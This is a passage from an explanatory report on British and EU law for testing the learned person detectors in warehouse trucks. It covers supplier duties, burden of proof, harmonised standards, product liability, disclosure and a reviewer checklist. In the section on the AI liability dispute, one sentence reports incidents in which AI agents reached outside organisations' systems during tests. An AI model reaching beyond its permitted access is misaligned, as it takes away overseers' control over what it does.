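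Going back to the previous version helps only if the update caused the problem. The maker can check by running that version on the recordings of the missed encounters. If it detects the people, the maker should restore it, and the earlier test results apply again as long as the warehouse has not changed. Restoring it also brings back its old faults, so the operator has to ban the silver rain capes again. If the previous version misses the people too, the surroundings are the more likely cause, and the trucks need a speed limit or a scanner until the maker has a better detector.

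In the EU, a maker with reason to believe that its trucks do not conform must act immediately under Article 10(9), and it must inform the national authorities if people are at risk. British law has a narrower duty. Section 6(1)(d) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires a supplier to take the steps necessary, so far as is reasonably practicable, to give its customers revised information when it becomes known that "anything" creates a serious risk.

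The word "anything" covers a bad update, a new uniform or a weakness that was there from the start. Suppose one customer reports that a truck failed to stop for somebody pushing a roll cage. The maker stages 20 similar encounters, and the detector misses 8 people. The maker now knows of a serious risk and has to tell every customer with that version. A useful warning would identify the version, describe the situation, and explain what to do in the meantime, such as keeping roll cages out of the trucks' aisles.

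Paragraph (d) has two weaknesses. First, it requires the supplier to pass on information but not to repair the truck. The operator, however, has its own duty to protect its staff and may have to stop using the truck once it knows of the risk. Second, the paragraph applies only once somebody knows of the risk, and it does not expressly require the supplier to monitor trucks after sale. A maker that records every miss will therefore have to send warnings that a maker without records never has to send.

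## Judging whether the testing was enough

Whether the truck maker's test file is good enough depends partly on who is judging it. Suppose someone outside the company has to do so. The file records 2,995 staged encounters without a miss, but only 60 involved people who crouched or used a wheelchair, and it gives no separate result for wheelchair users. The maker has sold 1,000 trucks, and one has failed to stop for a worker in a wheelchair and injured her.

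| Who reviews the file | What they can demand | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| British inspector, then a criminal court | Documents, answers to questions and access to the truck | The prosecution proves that the truck was unsafe, and the maker proves that it could not reasonably have done more |
| EU notified body, before sale | The technical documentation, a specimen and further tests | The maker shows that the detector meets the legal requirements, or gets no certificate |
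| National authority in the EU | The documentation, and source code where it needs it to check compliance | The authority gives reasons for ordering a correction or withdrawal |
| EU civil court, under the new liability rules | Relevant evidence that the maker holds, once the claim is plausible | The injured person proves the defect, the damage and the link between them, with help from presumptions |

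### The burden of proof in a British prosecution

In most criminal trials the prosecution has to prove every part of the offence. *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974) makes an exception for duties that apply so far as is reasonably practicable. The accused must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done", but only has to show that this is more likely than not.

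In February 1975, an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof back to the prosecution. Harold Walker replied that defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, *Health and Safety Breaches Proof*, 1975). That is true of a maker that wrote down its limit, its assumed chance of a flaw and its stopping rule before it tested, but one that stopped when the money ran out has to construct its argument after the accident, when a court has less reason to believe it.

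The exception clearly covers the safety duty in section 6(1)(a). But the testing duty in paragraph (b) lacks the words "reasonably practicable", so a prosecutor who charged only a failure to test might have to prove that a further test was necessary. Charging the maker with supplying an unsafe truck would be easier, and the maker would then have to produce the test file in its defence.

The file in the example would not help the maker much. For about £3,000, the maker could have staged 149 encounters with people who crouch or use wheelchairs, with a 95 per cent chance of exposing a miss rate of 1 in 50. Preventing the injuries from such a flaw was worth £414,400 in the earlier calculation. Even if the maker had put the chance of such a flaw at 1 per cent, the test would have been worth about £3,900 (0.01 × 0.95 × £414,400), which is more than it would have cost, so the maker could not show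 that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

Records can also count against a maker. In British Safety Council's *The impact of AI on health and safety prosecutions and sentencing*, two lawyers at Pinsent Masons discuss firms that use AI to monitor workplace safety. They write that if a firm's data pointed to a certain type of incident, the firm will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen one, and a court might increase its fine for ignoring the data. The same argument would apply to a truck maker's log of near misses. Not keeping a log to avoid this risk would be a poor strategy under section 40, because a maker without records has little with which to prove its case.

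### Which standards give a presumption of conformity

In EU conformity assessment, a maker has less to argue if it follows a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, for the AI Act, the Commission then checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, assessors presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though an authority with evidence to the contrary can still act.

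No harmonised standard yet covers how to test a learned detector in machinery. IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation* reports that, as of 21 October 2026, the Commission had not published its first list of harmonised standards under the new regulation. The old Machinery Directive had more than 800, and the Commission expected to carry over most of them, some with restrictions, and to publish the list before the end of the year. For example, restrictions on a standard for rolling mills that process plastics and rubber could cover the safety and reliability of control systems. If a truck standard were similarly restricted, the maker would have to prove the detector's reliability by other means.

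The old standards were not designed for learned components, so the European Commission also requested new ones for machinery with self-evolving safety functions and for autonomous mobile machinery. The deadline was 20 January 2026, and according to IBF Solutions, the standards bodies missed it for part of the work.

The AI Act has one harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a cross-sector standard and the first to support the Act. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The European Union lets machinery makers rely on AI Act standards until they have their own, but EN 18286 adds little for the detector. It covers how a company organises its work, so a maker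 could follow it without ever testing with a wheelchair user. The Commission also has yet to write the machinery requirements that would correspond to it.

Outsiders may also find it hard to learn how the remaining standards are progressing. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

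A firm that sells a frozen detector separately can declare conformity itself only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the relevant requirements. They do not yet, so the firm needs a notified body even if "self-evolving behaviour" is read narrowly. How the term is read still matters for a truck maker that builds the detector into its trucks.

Without a standard, the notified body must compare the file directly with the regulation's requirements. A draft European Commission request for standards says that assessors must take account of the state of the art when the maker designed and built the machine, and of technical and economic considerations consistent with a high degree of safety, so cost has some place in the EU assessment too. The body can use TR 5469 or AMLAS to organise its questions, but neither specifies how many encounters are enough. One body might accept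 60 encounters with the group while another might ask for 2,995, and the maker could take its detector to the more lenient one.

### How the new Product Liability Directive treats software

A conviction would not by itself compensate the injured worker. Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that the duties in section 6 carry criminal sanctions, not civil ones. In the EU she could claim under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. It covers products first sold or used commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Older trucks stay under the 1985 directive.

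The new directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, so a manufacturer with excellent test records can still lose a case. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, psychological harm and some damage to property or data. The warehouse operator could not claim for a rack that it used only for business.

The definition of a product includes software, and a component can be intangible, so the British question of whether a file is an "article" doesn't arise. The worker can sue both the truck's maker and the detector firm, and no contract between them can reduce what they owe her. The detector firm isn't liable if it proves that the truck's design caused the defect, for example because the truck's maker mounted the camera far too low. If the detector firm is small and the truck's maker has agreed by contract not to recover compensation from it,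 the truck's maker bears the whole cost.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including:

- the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale;
- the specific needs of the group of users for whom the maker intends the product;
- for a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so.

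The last of these could count heavily against the detector's maker. The detector exists to prevent collisions, so every miss defeats its purpose, including the one miss a year that the target rate allows each truck. A court need not treat a single miss as proof of a defect, because it must also weigh the other circumstances. A better version released later does not by itself make the old one defective either. But the maker chose the limit of 1 in 1,000 without the injured worker's agreement.

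### Disclosure and presumptions

The worker has to prove that the truck was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it can also order the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling it instead of handing over documents as they are. The worker might then get a table of encounters and misses by group instead of 2,995 video files.

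A court presumes that the product is defective in any of three situations:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the worker to prove the defect or the causal link, the court also presumes it once she shows that it is likely. A learned component gives her an especially good case for this presumption, because nobody can tell from the detector's millions of parameters why it missed her. The maker can rebut any of the presumptions.

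### When the file has no test for the injured person's group

To receive compensation, the worker has to prove that the truck was defective. A missing test is not enough by itself, but it could still decide the case because it affects what each side can prove.

If the maker never tested with wheelchair users, it has no results to withhold, so the presumption for failing to disclose evidence probably doesn't apply. But it also has no evidence to rebut the other presumptions. Its 2,995 encounters without a miss show little about a group that supplied 60 of them. The worker's expert could stage 149 encounters with people from her group and would probably see at least one miss.

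Results by group would also help her prove causation. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 50 people in her group and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. If it had detected people in her group as reliably as everyone else, 199 of every 200 misses in the group would not have happened. The detector's weakness on her group therefore very likely caused this miss. If she had only the overall miss rate of 1 in 2,000, which is half the permitted rate, the maker could argue that the detector was sound and the miss was bad luck.

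The maker could argue, though weakly, that the directive's reference to groups of users does not cover the worker because she was in the truck's path and not using it. The reference is only one item on an open list, and people in wheelchairs have as much reason as anyone else to expect a truck to stop for them.

### What remains of the undiscoverable-defect defence

Under the directive, a maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. Because this standard is objective, the maker's own ignorance is not a defence. Testing can reveal a defect in a learned component even if nobody could find it by inspecting the parameters. A test of 149 encounters would probably have revealed the weakness with wheelchair users, and a test of 100 would probably have revealed a reliance on high-visibility vests.

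The defence is stronger for a flaw that appears in 1 encounter in a million, since finding it could take 3 million staged encounters. But the directive does not mention the cost of discovery, and a claimant could argue that an automated search in simulation would have found the flaw. The person in a silver rain cape in front of a film-wrapped pallet is a harder case. One staged encounter would have revealed that failure, but only if somebody had thought of the combination. Courts will have to decide whether a defect is discoverable when the test for it is easy to run but hard to think of.

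Under the directive, a maker that can send software updates keeps control of the product after sale, and the defence also depends on what was known during that period. The maker cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after sale if it came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. The maker whose retrained detector began to miss people behind roll cages would be liable for that update. A maker would also be liable if its detector learned to ignore people while operating in a customer's warehouse, as long as the maker still controlled the software.

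Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain, though the directive may not allow that wording.

Many countries are late in passing the laws the directive requires. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed theirs, and 12 others had drafts. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament as of 4 December. An individual normally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. A worker injured in a country without the new law would therefore have to rely on the old one, which judges would interpret in line with the directive where they could.

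### The dispute over further AI liability rules

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, and withdrew it in 2025. On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wanted a liability act that also covered testing and development. Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus for the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

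The Commission took a similar position. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen had repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous AI agents. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, was among those who saw gaps in the law, after incidents in which AI agents reached outside organisations' systems during tests, so the division was not strictly between left and right.

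The Product Liability Directive already treats a defective detector much like a defective charger, so the phone charger is a poor example of what is missing. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is a better one. If a prototype truck hits a volunteer during a staged encounter, the maker may be able to argue that it had not yet put the truck on the market or into service. The volunteer would then have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault. Businesses cannot claim their losses under the directive either. Kokalari's answer does not cover these cases, because the AI Act is meant to prevent harm and does not determine who pays for it.

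### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no published British prosecution, EU machinery recall or refused certificate in which inadequate testing of a machine-learning component was the main issue. The nearest examples are American and concern other products and laws.

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing to test the accuracy of its facial recognition system before using it to look for shoplifters. The commission also alleged that false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology, so no court decided how much testing would have been enough.

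In the same year, Cruise recalled 950 driverless cars after one of them struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her while pulling over. The recall addressed a defect in how the software responded to a collision. Under American law, a recall depends on whether a vehicle is unsafe, so nobody had to establish that Cruise's testing was inadequate.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that makers test well. The Machinery Regulation's assessment procedures for self-evolving components do not apply until 20 January 2027, so no notified body can yet have refused a certificate under them. Prosecutors may also prefer a simpler charge, such as an employer's failure to keep people and trucks apart. Even a detector with twice the permitted miss rate would cause only about two incapacitating injuries a year across the whole fleet, which is too few for an inspector to notice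 a pattern. The lack of cases also does not show that the duties are unenforceable, but it leaves makers and inspectors with no decided case from which to learn how much testing is enough.

### Questions for reviewing a test file

An assessor can expose most of the failures described in earlier sections with eight questions:

1. Did the maker define a miss, describe the use and set the limit before it tested? Otherwise a detector that fails in dim aisles can pass in a bright hall.
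2. Does the file count encounters? A detector can score well on single images and still fail to stop the truck, because its mistakes come in runs.
3. How many different people took part? Repeated encounters with the same volunteers add little evidence.
4. How many earlier versions took the test, and did each get fresh encounters? Each further attempt gives a bad detector another chance to pass by luck.
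5. What are the numbers of encounters and misses for each group? A good overall miss rate concealed a dangerous one for people who crouch or use wheelchairs.
6. Did the volunteers share anything that made them easier to find? The detector that had learned to look for vests passed every test in which people wore them.
7. Did the maker test the complete truck as sold? A truck that ran faster than the detector's certificate assumed could not stop in time.
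8. Is the tested version the one now on the truck, and how would the maker notice a rise in misses? The retrained detector had the same total as the old one but missed different people.

An assessor with little time can start by asking for the number of earlier versions and the counts for each group. A maker that kept proper records can supply both in minutes. A poor answer does not prove the detector is dangerous, but it often points to a cheap test that would help to find out, such as 149 encounters with wheelchair users for the injured worker's truck.
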